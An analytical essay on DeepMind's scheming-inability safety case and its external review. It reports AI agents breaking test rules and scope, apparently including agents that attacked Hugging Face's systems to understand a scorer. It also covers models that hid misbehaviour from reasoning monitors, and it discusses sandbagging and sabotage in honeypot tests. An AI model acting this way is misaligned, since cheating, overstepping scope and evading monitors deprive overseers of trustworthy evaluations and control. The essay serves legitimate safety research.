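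The reviewers' "moderate" rating seems too harsh for the claim about behaviour. They argue that a lack of agency or poor tool use could also explain the failures, but a model that fails because it uses tools badly still fails to show the behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed all 50 attempts on most of the tasks, which is strong evidence about how it behaves under those conditions. The other explanations matter when DeepMind infers a lack of awareness from that behaviour, so the "weak" rating for that inference is easier to defend.

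Weak confirmation still supports DeepMind's claim. The reviewers call the failures useful evidence, and they don't claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the awareness needed to scheme. They also admit that the weighing exercise helped mainly by making them examine the evidence from several angles, and that its outputs "were not directly useful". The labels are therefore best read as two people's considered opinion.

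### Eleven tasks or three tests

Barrett and colleagues count the nine configuration tasks as one test, which leaves about three distinct tests instead of eleven.

Suppose, for illustration, that each independent failure doubles the odds that a model lacks basic situational awareness. Eleven independent failures would multiply the odds by 2,048, while three would multiply them by only 8. Someone who started with even odds would end up seeing about a 0.05% chance that the model has the ability after eleven failures, and about an 11% chance after three.

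The truth probably lies between these two figures, because the nine configuration tasks are similar but not identical. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed one of them fairly often and never passed most of the others. If the first failure of the nine doubled the odds and each of the other eight multiplied them by 1.2, the nine would multiply the odds by about 8.6. Failures on the other two tasks, which involve a broken tool and a log, would raise this to about 34, for a confidence of 97%.

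DeepMind's inability claim faces a further problem that the reviewers don't raise. If all nine tasks test one ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that ability when it restored the disabled tool 21 times. DeepMind could reply that the tasks differ enough for a model to manage one and not the others. But if success on one task is such weak evidence of success on the next, failure on all eleven is weak evidence about which facts a model might notice in a real company. To support its claim, DeepMind would have to explain why failure on these tasks predicts failure in new situations even though success on one doesn't predict success on another.

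### Where to set the pass mark

The overlap between tasks also distorts the total score. A model that repairs the broken tool and uses the log well, but never looks in a configuration file, would pass two of the eleven tasks, or 18%. If the nine configuration tasks counted as one test, the same model would pass two of three. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model able to scheme should pass more than half of the tasks. This model would meet that threshold only if the configuration tasks were counted as one.

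The reviewers list the choice of threshold as a defeater because DeepMind set it arbitrarily, and they note that DeepMind itself had described thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". A reader made a similar point in a comment on *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming*, DeepMind's summary of the research. The reader suggested that passing any of the stealth tests should defeat the safety case, because a scheming model would need to exploit only a few of a practically infinite number of weaknesses.

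A threshold of one pass would be cautious, but a developer would learn very little from it. One of the simpler stealth scenarios asks the model to work a numeric code into an email, and a model could do that yet fail at anything that takes several steps. It would be better to test people who clearly have basic situational awareness. If engineers who knew nothing about the hidden limits usually solved ten of the eleven tasks, a score of two would be a real gap. If they usually solved four, the tasks would be too hard to show that anyone lacks *basic* awareness.

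### One session at a time

Most of the tasks take place in a single session, so they don't measure awareness that builds up over repeated use. For example, an agent with a memory file might learn who approves its work during one job and which records its managers keep during another.

Memory can greatly increase a model's chance of completing a plan. The hypothetical plan from the discussion of Gemini 3.1 Pro requires five discoveries, each with a 20% chance of being made in a given session. If the model starts from scratch every time, it has about a 0.03% chance of making all five in a single session, and about a 0.3% chance of doing so at least once in ten sessions. If it keeps what it learns, it has an 89% chance of making any one discovery within ten sessions, and a 57% chance of making all five. Its ability in each session is the same in both cases, so it would get the same low score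 on a single-session test.

These figures assume that the model writes down what it finds and later recognises why it matters. Memory can also preserve a mistaken conclusion. Developers could measure the effect of memory by repeating the tasks with it switched on. Until they do, a low score from single sessions is weak evidence about an agent that keeps its memory between sessions.

### Awareness or agency

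Barrett and colleagues also object that the tasks test agency instead of awareness, since the result also depends on persistence and skill with tools. This objection is weakened by DeepMind's definition of situational awareness, which includes using knowledge to pursue a goal. A model that understands its oversight but cannot act on that understanding cannot carry out a harmful scheme. Whether a particular model lacks awareness or agency may therefore not matter to the claim that it is safe today.

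The difference matters more for how long the claim stays true. Developers work hard on agency because customers want models that can finish long jobs. If a model already understands its circumstances and is held back only by poor tool use, a better scaffold could fix that within weeks, but it might do little for a model that doesn't connect what it reads about language models with itself. DeepMind expected its case to cover the immediate successors of the tested models, so it needed to know which kind of weakness it was relying on.

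The reviewers point out that DeepMind did not use interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a neural network, to look for awareness that a model did not act on. A simpler check would be to ask the model after a failed attempt what had stopped it. A correct answer would suggest that the model could have identified the problem during the attempt, although it might have worked this out only when asked.

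### When the deployment supplies the awareness

In a real deployment, prompts, tools and memory files may give a model much of the information it would otherwise have to discover. Barrett and colleagues argue that the model itself then needs less situational awareness, so DeepMind may have set its requirement too high.

They describe a deployed system as having eleven components, including prompts, memory, tools, monitors and the people who assign and review the work. They say DeepMind's tests cover only one component, the language model. This is an exaggeration, because the situational awareness tasks also include tools and a scaffold. But the tasks do not reproduce the instructions, retrieved documents and memories that an agent might accumulate over months of use at one company.

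The objection is strong because "lacks situational awareness" can mean two things. It can mean that a model can't find out about its circumstances unaided, which is what the tasks measure, or that it has no knowledge of them from any source while it is working. A model needs that knowledge to cause severe harm by scheming, but a memory file can supply it as easily as the model's own investigation. DeepMind's argument works only if the phrase means the same thing in the premise about harm and in the premise about the model.

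Models score much higher on the easy versions of the tasks, which suggests that supplied information helps them, if those versions differ mainly in giving more hints. However, a hint written for a specific task is more helpful than most of what a model would read at work, where a company's documents contain thousands of facts irrelevant to the job. The model would still have to find the fact that mattered and see how to use it. Testers could measure whether models can do this by placing the relevant fact, without comment, in an ordinary-looking document among many irrelevant ones. If scores stayed low, the objection would weaken DeepMind's case much less.

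The reviewers overstate the objection. One of their defeaters is that a model with stealth and "zero situational awareness" could still cause severe harm, because someone might supply the missing information in its prompt. But a model that understands and uses that information has some situational awareness. Another defeater concerns models with leaked passwords or too much access. Such a model could certainly do damage without understanding its position, but the damage would be accidental rather than the result of scheming.

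Accidents still matter to the wording of DeepMind's main claim, which is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The claim does not mention scheming. The reviewers believe DeepMind left it broad on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. They recommend either narrowing the claim or adding arguments that address the other routes to harm.

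They also recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, instead of at least one of them. This would protect the conclusion if severe harm turned out not to require both, but DeepMind could no longer rely on the model lacking just one, which is the main convenience of the argument. The case would be much harder to make for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has near-perfect scores on three of the situational awareness tasks.

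### No minimum level in the literature

DeepMind had cited the essay by Cotra and the paper by Ngo and colleagues for the claim that severe harm requires basic situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues read both and found that neither sets a minimum level of awareness.

Cotra describes a model that develops unintended goals in training and deceives its overseers by reasoning about its situation. Her scenario supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness, but it doesn't establish how much or how to measure it. Ngo and colleagues also treat situational awareness as an important condition for deception, but they discuss failures that don't require it, such as a model exploiting a flaw in how its developers reward it.

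DeepMind cited three more works when discussing the kind and level of awareness required. *Taken out of context* and the paper on the Situational Awareness Dataset measure situational awareness without identifying a dangerous level. DeepMind's own 2024 tests come closer because they link a model's knowledge of itself to action, but they don't identify a dangerous level either.

This gap matters more than a missing definition usually would. Nobody has said what level is needed for severe harm, so nobody can tell whether a model that misses a cap on its own output falls below it. A licensing office would have the same problem if it required drivers to have "basic eyesight" but never decided how far they must be able to see. If an applicant failed to read tiny print on a distant chart, the office would learn something about the applicant's eyes, but not whether they were good enough for driving.

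### Accidents that ordinary checks did not stop

DeepMind's demanding stealth requirement depends on the premise that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. It labels its support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. They offer two counter-examples:

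- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. The estimated losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The losses exceeded $460 million.

In both incidents, someone with access to a powerful system made a change without stealth, and the ordinary checks did not stop it.

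The examples are less decisive than the reviewers suggest. Knight Capital's losses fall below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Losses from the CrowdStrike outage exceed it, but it is doubtful whether the outage would meet DeepMind's description of incidents that "significantly harm humanity". Both were also accidents, so they show that a disastrous change can get past ordinary checks, but not that someone could produce one at will. The engineers at both companies presumably expected their changes to work, whereas a saboteur would have to know in advance which change would cause the damage and escape notice.

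Still, DeepMind claims that a model *could not* cause severe harm, and a single example can refute a claim that strong. A harmful change that looks like an honest mistake may need very little concealment. The Société Générale case, which the reviewers mention in passing, fits the premise better than either accident, because a trader at the French bank deliberately hid his positions from the people meant to check them.

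The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. An AI system can work faster than its reviewers and produce more than they can read, and many copies of the same model may share the same fault. Reviewers get tired and may come to trust a system that is usually right. In DeepMind's own test of decision sabotage, in which a model tries to push a person towards a bad hiring decision, models swayed decisions undetected 35 to 56% of the time. Companies also use AI to help write the software that monitors AI, so a model might affect the checks on its successors.

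All of this weakens the claim about stealth more than the claim about situational awareness, so DeepMind's case now depends more on the eleven tasks.

### What counts in DeepMind's favour

Barrett and colleagues praise the safety case for stating a clear claim, setting out its argument openly and avoiding the harder problem of proving that a model has good goals. They call the tests thoughtful and commend DeepMind for releasing them. They could examine the argument in detail only because DeepMind had published it. They attribute the argument's shortcomings to the state of the field.

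The review lists 20 defeaters and marks ten of them as already noted by DeepMind, including the possibilities that the tasks were too hard or too specific, that elicitation was poor, and that a model might be sandbagging. The ten new ones include the arbitrary threshold, the narrow range of tasks, and the possibility that a model might gain situational awareness from its deployment. The reviewers complain that DeepMind named the ten it had already noted without showing why the remaining risk was acceptable.

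The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard they consider appropriate for a deployment decision, although they could not establish that anyone had used it for one. They came up with 14 possible purposes for it, from supporting a decision to encouraging further research. If DeepMind meant it as research, the company had less reason to specify which teams would use the model or who could shut it down.

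But some of the criticism applies equally whether the purpose was research or a release decision. DeepMind drew a conclusion about "real deployment", and the overlapping tasks and undefined threshold weaken it.

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Google's April 2026 framework allows the company to consider safeguards and a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. This would address part of the criticism, but there is no public sign that the review influenced the change.

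### Is aviation the right standard?

The reviewers argue that a model able to cause severe harm across a company like Google deserves the strictest treatment. They compare it with systems in the top categories of ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, and DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. They would expect numerical risk targets, several independent kinds of evidence and an independent assessment at that level.

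They also mention that developers of such systems must typically demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion. Testing like DeepMind's could not come close to demonstrating this. If a dangerous event never occurs in *n* independent trials, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Fifty attempts at a task without a success give a limit of about 6%. To reach one in a billion, testers would need about three billion attempts without a success, and the attempts would have to resemble real use.

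Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that testing alone cannot reach this figure for conventional systems either. Engineers in those industries also rely on evidence about how a system was designed and how the organisation behind it works. Feakins and colleagues make the same point about aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, not just because they pass their final tests. They criticise AI safety cases that focus mainly on the finished model. By that standard, eleven tasks could only be part of the evidence, however well designed they were.

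The comparison with aviation has limits, because an engine cannot recognise a test and engineers understand how its parts work far better than anyone understands a large neural network. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* acknowledges "very significant difficulties" in producing credible numbers for confidence. A developer that had to state a probability of one in a billion might invent the figure. Another danger is "paper safety", safety engineers' term for writing a convincing document instead of making the system safer.

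Feakins and colleagues recommend a more practical test for AI, taken from British safety regulation. The people responsible for a risk must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they may stop when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A developer would need a good reason for leaving out an affordable precaution, but wouldn't have to prove that disaster is almost impossible.

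A full case for a real deployment takes a lot of work. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, says Anthropic's pilot report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. He also found that working on real deployments revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. Much of what DeepMind's reviewers asked for would take far less work. DeepMind could narrow the wording of its main claim, name the deployment it has in mind and run the same eleven tasks with memory switched on. Under the British test, it would need a good reason not to make these changes.

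## May to September 2026: what models did outside the task suite

A model that lacks situational awareness should lack it everywhere, not just in DeepMind's eleven tasks. In the summer of 2026, AI models detected facts about their own situation that their instructions didn't mention, and used them to get around the rules of cybersecurity tests. The best-documented cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic models, so they don't directly contradict DeepMind's claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they help show how much a model's failures on a fixed set of tasks can reveal about its behaviour elsewhere.

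### Cheating in cyber tests

The most systematic evidence comes from *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of letters and numbers, called a flag. Each test has a scope and rules, and AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope or breaks a rule to take a shortcut to its goal. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

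AISI used another language model as a monitor to check the record of each run for attempts at cheating. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it against examples that people had found. The monitor may still have missed some attempts, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. The Decoder's news article *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for each of the five models.

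| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, so it could be off by about three percentage points either way by chance. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the three OpenAI models' rates are too close to rank, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is probably real. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. AISI concluded that the rate depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, so a low rate doesn't mean a model is less able to cheat.

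Some kinds of cheating take more situational awareness than others. A model needs to know very little about its own situation to search the internet for the answer. To probe the evaluation software, it has to work out that a program is running the test and might reveal the solution. Attacking the computer it runs on also takes some understanding of where it is. AISI found all three kinds of cheating, so the rates in the table don't show how often models used facts about their own situation.

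In one case, AISI had misconfigured a test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for ways to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. DeepMind had attributed its models' failures partly to a lack of curiosity, but this model was willing to explore.

However, a cyber test makes such things easier to notice. A model told to break into a computer is already looking for weaknesses, while a model in one of DeepMind's tasks starts with an ordinary job, such as writing a long document. The same model might probe the evaluation software in a cyber test and never look for a cap on its output during office work. AISI doesn't report how the five models score on DeepMind's tasks, so its study can't show how often this happens. Testers could find out by giving the same model both kinds of test. If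 models that failed most of DeepMind's tasks often probed the evaluation software in cyber tests, the failures would be weak evidence of what those models notice when they have a strong reason to look.

### Cheating and intent

AISI's term "cheating" does not necessarily imply that a model meant to deceive anyone. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, they did not reliably mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. Scheming is deliberate, so a model that misread the rules was not scheming. But misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for some runs, in which the model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took the action anyway.

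The models' written reasoning often did not reveal the misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it adjusts how much it writes for each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. This is a problem for DeepMind's plan to fall back on monitoring written reasoning. Many of these shortcuts were probably easy, so monitoring could still catch complicated sabotage while missing a lot of simpler misbehaviour.

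### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI for a total of six days to study what the agents had done and why. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

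The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cyber tests in which an agent must use one specified weakness in a program to obtain a flag. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal system. About 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

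The Decoder and others initially reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their answers. They could already work out the flags without solving the tasks, but they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check their records and reject any flag obtained improperly. They were looking for information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer.

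METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer. About 60 were mainly trying to understand it or get access to its code, while about 30 were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail and notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

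The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set it up to check how they obtained their flags, so they could have received full marks just by submitting the flags.

### What the agents knew about their situation

The agents at OpenAI showed every part of situational awareness as DeepMind defines it. They worked out that many of their tasks were impossible, discovered that other agents were running alongside them, and tried hard to learn how a program would evaluate them.

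Their mistake about the scorer is only weak evidence against this. An employee who wrongly believes that her manager reads all her emails still knows that she is under oversight and changes her behaviour because of it. The mistake also suggests that partial awareness can be more dangerous than full awareness, because the agents would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face if they had known how the scorer worked.

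Most of the agents also did not have to discover these facts themselves, because they could read about them in messages from other agents. Barrett and colleagues had warned that a deployment can supply awareness that a model lacks, and at OpenAI it came from other agents. If each of 1,000 independent agents has only a 0.1% chance of discovering some fact about its oversight, at least one will probably discover it. If the agents can exchange messages, the rest can then use it too. A test that runs one agent at a time would still give each agent a score close to zero.

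The agents' motive makes little difference to what they were able to do. Someone who learns the guards' schedule to slip out for a cigarette could also use it to plan a robbery. But the ability may have been fairly narrow. Developers train models partly by rewarding high scores, so a model may be much better at reasoning about a scorer than about a security team or a manager. Balesni and colleagues left open how well such abilities carry over from one situation to another, and the incident doesn't settle the question.

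### How close the agents came to scheming

Scheming has to be covert as well as deliberate. The agents acted deliberately. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and a few limited what they did for ethical reasons, but most carried on. One justified carrying on by noting that its task was impossible and that other agents were already taking part.

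The agents were only partly covert. Some falsified parts of their own records in small experiments to mislead the scorer later, and agents often tried to get past automated security checks. But METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. They appear to have been aiming for a passing score, and sometimes also trying to help other agents. The investigation found no evidence of a lasting goal that the agents were hiding from OpenAI.

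The agents' situational awareness is clear from what they did and from tens of thousands of messages they sent one another. The evidence that they weren't hiding from people is weaker, because the records were far too long for three people to read and METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. METR warns that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made its summaries too charitable, and it can't rule out that Sol misled the investigators on purpose. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse.

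The incident also raises doubts about DeepMind's premise that ordinary checks stop all but the stealthiest agents. These agents made little effort to avoid human attention, yet the attack lasted about two days before Hugging Face shut them out. Checks on employees also work partly because colleagues report one another. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

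But this was not a fair test of default oversight, because OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. METR thinks those filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. The same applies to a later case at AISI, which gives the agents in its cyber tests access to the open internet and disables some of their safety filters. Security monitoring caught those agents only after they had acted. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, and AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

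### DeepMind tests what its models tend to do

DeepMind had already begun to study its models' tendencies as well as their abilities. In May 2026 it published two papers on whether Gemini models would undermine safeguards given the opportunity, along with a summary, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*.

*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) placed Gemini models in 17 simulated work situations that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage. In some, a misaligned model would have a reason to preserve itself or gain power. In others, sabotage would help the model finish a legitimate job in a way the user did not want. Another AI model, called the auditor, simulated the surroundings. In similar tests, the auditor had often pushed the model towards misbehaviour, sometimes by writing the beginning of its misaligned reasoning. Gram can also run with an auditor that only simulates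 the situation and watches.

The second paper, *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026), used honeypots. In computer security, a honeypot is a system that lures attackers so that defenders can detect them. The team gave Gemini models coding jobs in the software that Google's safety researchers use. They did not plant any weaknesses, because the job itself gave the model a chance to do damage. In one example, the model reviews changes to a program that looks for scheming, including an upgrade to the AI model that does the checking. A misaligned model might realise that the program monitors models like itself and find an excuse to undo the upgrade, which a model simply doing its job would have no reason to do.

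The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the honeypots. In some runs they added what they call an agency prompt, which encouraged situational awareness or the pursuit of goals. In others they gave the model a hidden goal, such as getting legal personhood for language models.

| Test | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated work | The auditor only watches | Misbehaviour in about 2 to 3% of runs |
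| Simulated work | The auditor tries to provoke misbehaviour | Misbehaviour in up to 8% of runs |
| Honeypot | No added prompt | No scheming |
| Honeypot | Agency prompt, no hidden goal | Rare scheming, by Gemini 3.1 Pro only and with 2 of the 10 prompts |
| Honeypot | Hidden goal | Some scheming or attempted sabotage |

The honeypot results are stronger evidence about ordinary use than the simulated ones, because the jobs closely match work that Google gives its models. But any test of practical size could easily miss sabotage that a model attempts in one run out of several thousand.

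### Role-play and excessive goal-seeking

DeepMind attributes most of the misbehaviour in the simulated situations to two habits, the first of which is excessive role-play. When Gemini recognises a situation as fictional, it tends to play along, and in a story about a misaligned AI it may act as that AI. Lindner and colleagues found that sabotage fell to nearly zero when they made the situations more realistic and removed hints that encouraged misbehaviour.

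Small changes in wording could have a large effect. In one situation, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet containing a recommendation to replace the model, and sabotaged the work in 6.2% of runs. When the researchers removed a sentence threatening to wipe the model's weights (the numbers that make up its neural network), the rate fell to 0.2%.

In a reply to comments on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the research team does not dismiss role-play as harmless. They say that a model whose behaviour depends too much on particular phrases is effectively misaligned, because people will never manage to avoid all such phrases. Role-play matters even less for an inability argument, because a model that does something while playing a role has shown that it can do it. An action that only works on simulated software might not show this, but the honeypots use real software.

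The second habit is excessive goal-seeking, in which the model pursues its assigned goal and ignores limits the user would expect it to respect. DeepMind says this seems to get stronger as models become more capable. AISI found no such trend in cheating, but it compared models from two developers that train them differently, while DeepMind compared its own models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed a similar but more extreme habit, because they broke explicit rules as well as unstated ones.

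### Why good behaviour cannot restore an inability claim

Balesni and colleagues multiply the chance that a model can scheme by the chance that a capable model will scheme. DeepMind's inability argument assumes the chance that a capable model will scheme is 100% and relies on a low chance that the model can. Suppose a developer puts that low chance at 5%. If a later model can certainly scheme, the developer can keep the product at 5% only by showing that the model has at most a 5% chance of choosing to. Honeypot results can help to show this, but the developer would then be arguing that the model is trustworthy.

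A good record in a propensity test is also informative only if the model could have behaved badly. A model that doesn't know how to sabotage a program shows no restraint by not doing it. The researchers checked that Gemini 3.1 Pro would scheme in their honeypots when they gave it hidden goals and agency prompts. It schemed in all of them, more often than without such prompts. This makes its good behaviour without the prompts more reassuring, but only because it has at least some of the ability it would have to lack for an inability argument to hold.

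The only agency prompts that led to scheming without a hidden goal were ones designed to encourage situational awareness. Scheming was most common when the software monitored models like the one doing the work. These results, too, suggest that the models connected what they were reading with their own position, although the researchers' prompts had encouraged some of them to do so.

DeepMind concludes that its models "can be prompted into sophisticated scheming behavior", but this doesn't show that they could cause severe harm. The researchers recognised the scheming, and a model might scheme in a test environment without being stealthy enough to get past the checks at a real company. DeepMind could still argue that Gemini lacks stealth, but it would need evidence from stealth tests, because a model's good behaviour when nobody has given it a hidden goal isn't evidence of how well it could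 hide one.

If a model really is unable to scheme, no prompt from anyone will make it do so. A propensity result, by contrast, applies only to conditions like those in the test, because a new prompt or further training can change how the model behaves. The result is also less reliable if the model behaves well because it has recognised the test. DeepMind measures abilities separately, partly to limit the harm if someone deliberately tells a model to misbehave.

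Scores on the eleven tasks also depend on more than ability, because most of the tasks reward excessive goal-seeking. If DeepMind trained this habit out of Gemini, the model's scores could fall even though it understood its situation as well as before.

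## July to November 2026: whether a model might fail on purpose

A model may also score badly because it recognises the test and deliberately holds back, which is called sandbagging. DeepMind listed sandbagging among the reasons its safety case might fail, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* objects that DeepMind gave no proof that its models weren't doing this. The objection has grown more serious because the newest models from Google and OpenAI recognise more often when someone is testing them.

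### Who can fail on purpose

To fail the output token task on purpose, a model has to notice the cap, guess that the testers want to see whether it raises the cap, and leave the cap alone. The first two steps require situational awareness, so only a model that has it can fail deliberately. Balesni and colleagues pointed out this circularity in 2024.

In a hypothetical group of 200 models, half have the ability. A model without it fails 95% of the time, and a model that has it and tries fails 20% of the time. Ten of the models with the ability are schemers that always hold back.

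| | Fail | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models without the ability | 95 | 5 |
| 90 able models that try | 18 | 72 |
| 10 able models that hold back | 10 | 0 |

A failure is still evidence against the ability here, since able models make up half of all the models but only 23% of those that fail. But schemers make up 5% of all the models and 8% of those that fail, because most of the harmless able models pass while all ten schemers fail. A developer who clears every model that fails will therefore clear every schemer.

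### The likelihood ratio with holding back

If *h* is the chance that an able model holds back, and *f* is the chance that it fails when it tries, then

P(fail | has the ability) = h + (1 − h) × f

With the same invented failure rates, the likelihood ratio for a failure falls quickly as *h* rises.

| Chance that an able model holds back | Likelihood ratio for a failure | Confidence that the model lacks the ability, starting from even odds |
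|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.75 | 83% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 77% |
| 25% | 2.4 | 70% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 100% | 0.95 | 49% |

In the last row, a failure is very slight evidence that the model *has* the ability, because a model without it occasionally passes by luck.

Better tools and clearer prompts reduce only *f*. If an able model fails on purpose half the time, the ratio cannot rise above 1.9, even if the model never fails by accident.

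More tasks help little if the model decides once whether to try on the whole set. If models always try and their failures are independent, three failures give a ratio of about 107. If an able model instead holds back on all three tasks half the time, and otherwise tries on all three, the ratio is only 1.7.

The reviewers demand proof that a model never holds back, which no developer could provide and the argument doesn't need. With these invented numbers, the ratio stays above 3 as long as an able model holds back less than about 15% of the time. DeepMind could argue for a limit like that, but it would need evidence about how often its models recognise a test, what reason they might have to fail it, and whether they could fail convincingly.

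### Skill and motive

Models can fail convincingly on purpose, at least when people set them up to. Researchers at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, showed that both leading and smaller models could aim for a chosen score on a capability test. The researchers either prompted the models to do this or trained them to show their full ability only after a password. They had less success getting a strong model to reproduce a weaker model's individual answers. A tester who compares the pattern of mistakes as well as the total therefore has some chance of telling a strong model that is failing on purpose from a weaker one.

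A model's motive for sandbagging is harder to establish. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari describes two broad reasons that Anthropic's 2026 risk report gives for sandbagging. A model might be reluctant to behave dishonestly, or it might have a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces. A person could also instruct a model to underperform.

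An honest model's aversion to the task can therefore lower its score as much as scheming can. This is most likely in DeepMind's stealth tests, where the testers give the model a devious objective. Such a model may be safe to use, but its low score would still mislead a developer about what it could do with a different prompt or further training.

The report also describes an unfinished experiment with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic trained this version to seek high scores by any means, including shortcuts that the testers had not intended. It cheated more on impossible coding problems than the original model, which had not had this training. But when the researchers presented the problems as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less and often explained that the test called for not cheating. Presenting the problems this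 way made no significant difference to the original model.

The experiment shows a model adjusting its behaviour to what it believes a test rewards. On DeepMind's tasks, this would usually raise scores, because the model is given an ordinary assignment and does best by completing it. It would lead to sandbagging only if the model worked out that the test was really measuring its situational awareness and concluded that a low score was better.

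### Anthropic's case for its own models

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on 14 August that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the risk report. Anthropic later attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the higher estimate is not a finding that its models were sandbagging.

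The misalignment part of the report concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the most important claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", Anthropic's term for the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it relies on to evaluate models and limit the harm they do.

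Much of the rest depends on that claim. Anthropic has not seen its models carry out serious covert sabotage, and this is good evidence only if the models could not have hidden it. The argument is sound in form, but it requires knowing how well the models can hide sabotage.

Anthropic's evidence about covert capabilities comes largely from tests in which its models do badly at reasoning without writing the steps down, leaving incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. A model with strong covert capabilities might do badly in these tests on purpose, so Anthropic's case has the same circularity as DeepMind's. Anthropic acknowledges that it may have misjudged these capabilities, and that many of its other claims would fail if it had.

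Kumari reports that Anthropic also thinks models might understand their oversight better than researchers believe. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses in its monitoring, none mentioned certain weaknesses it already knew about. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that had found a weakness and hoped to use it would have had good reason not to mention it.

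According to thezvi, Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests of alignment. The blogger expects a larger effect, especially if a model is dangerously misaligned. The invented models above illustrate why the effect could be larger for such a model. Only ten of the 200 hold back, which barely changes the average result but determines the result for those ten.

### Recognition that a model does not mention

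When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could count only the conversations in which the model said it suspected a test. Researchers have since begun to look inside the neural network for signs that a model recognizes a test. Alexa Pan compares what Anthropic has published about several Claude models in *Notes on Evaluation Awareness in Recent Anthropic System Cards*.

Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. It did not mention this in most of the turns where it showed such awareness. During real work inside Anthropic, it showed signs of awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. The model had therefore detected some difference between Anthropic's tests and ordinary work, although Anthropic cautions that the rate of awareness might be higher in real work with more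 at stake.

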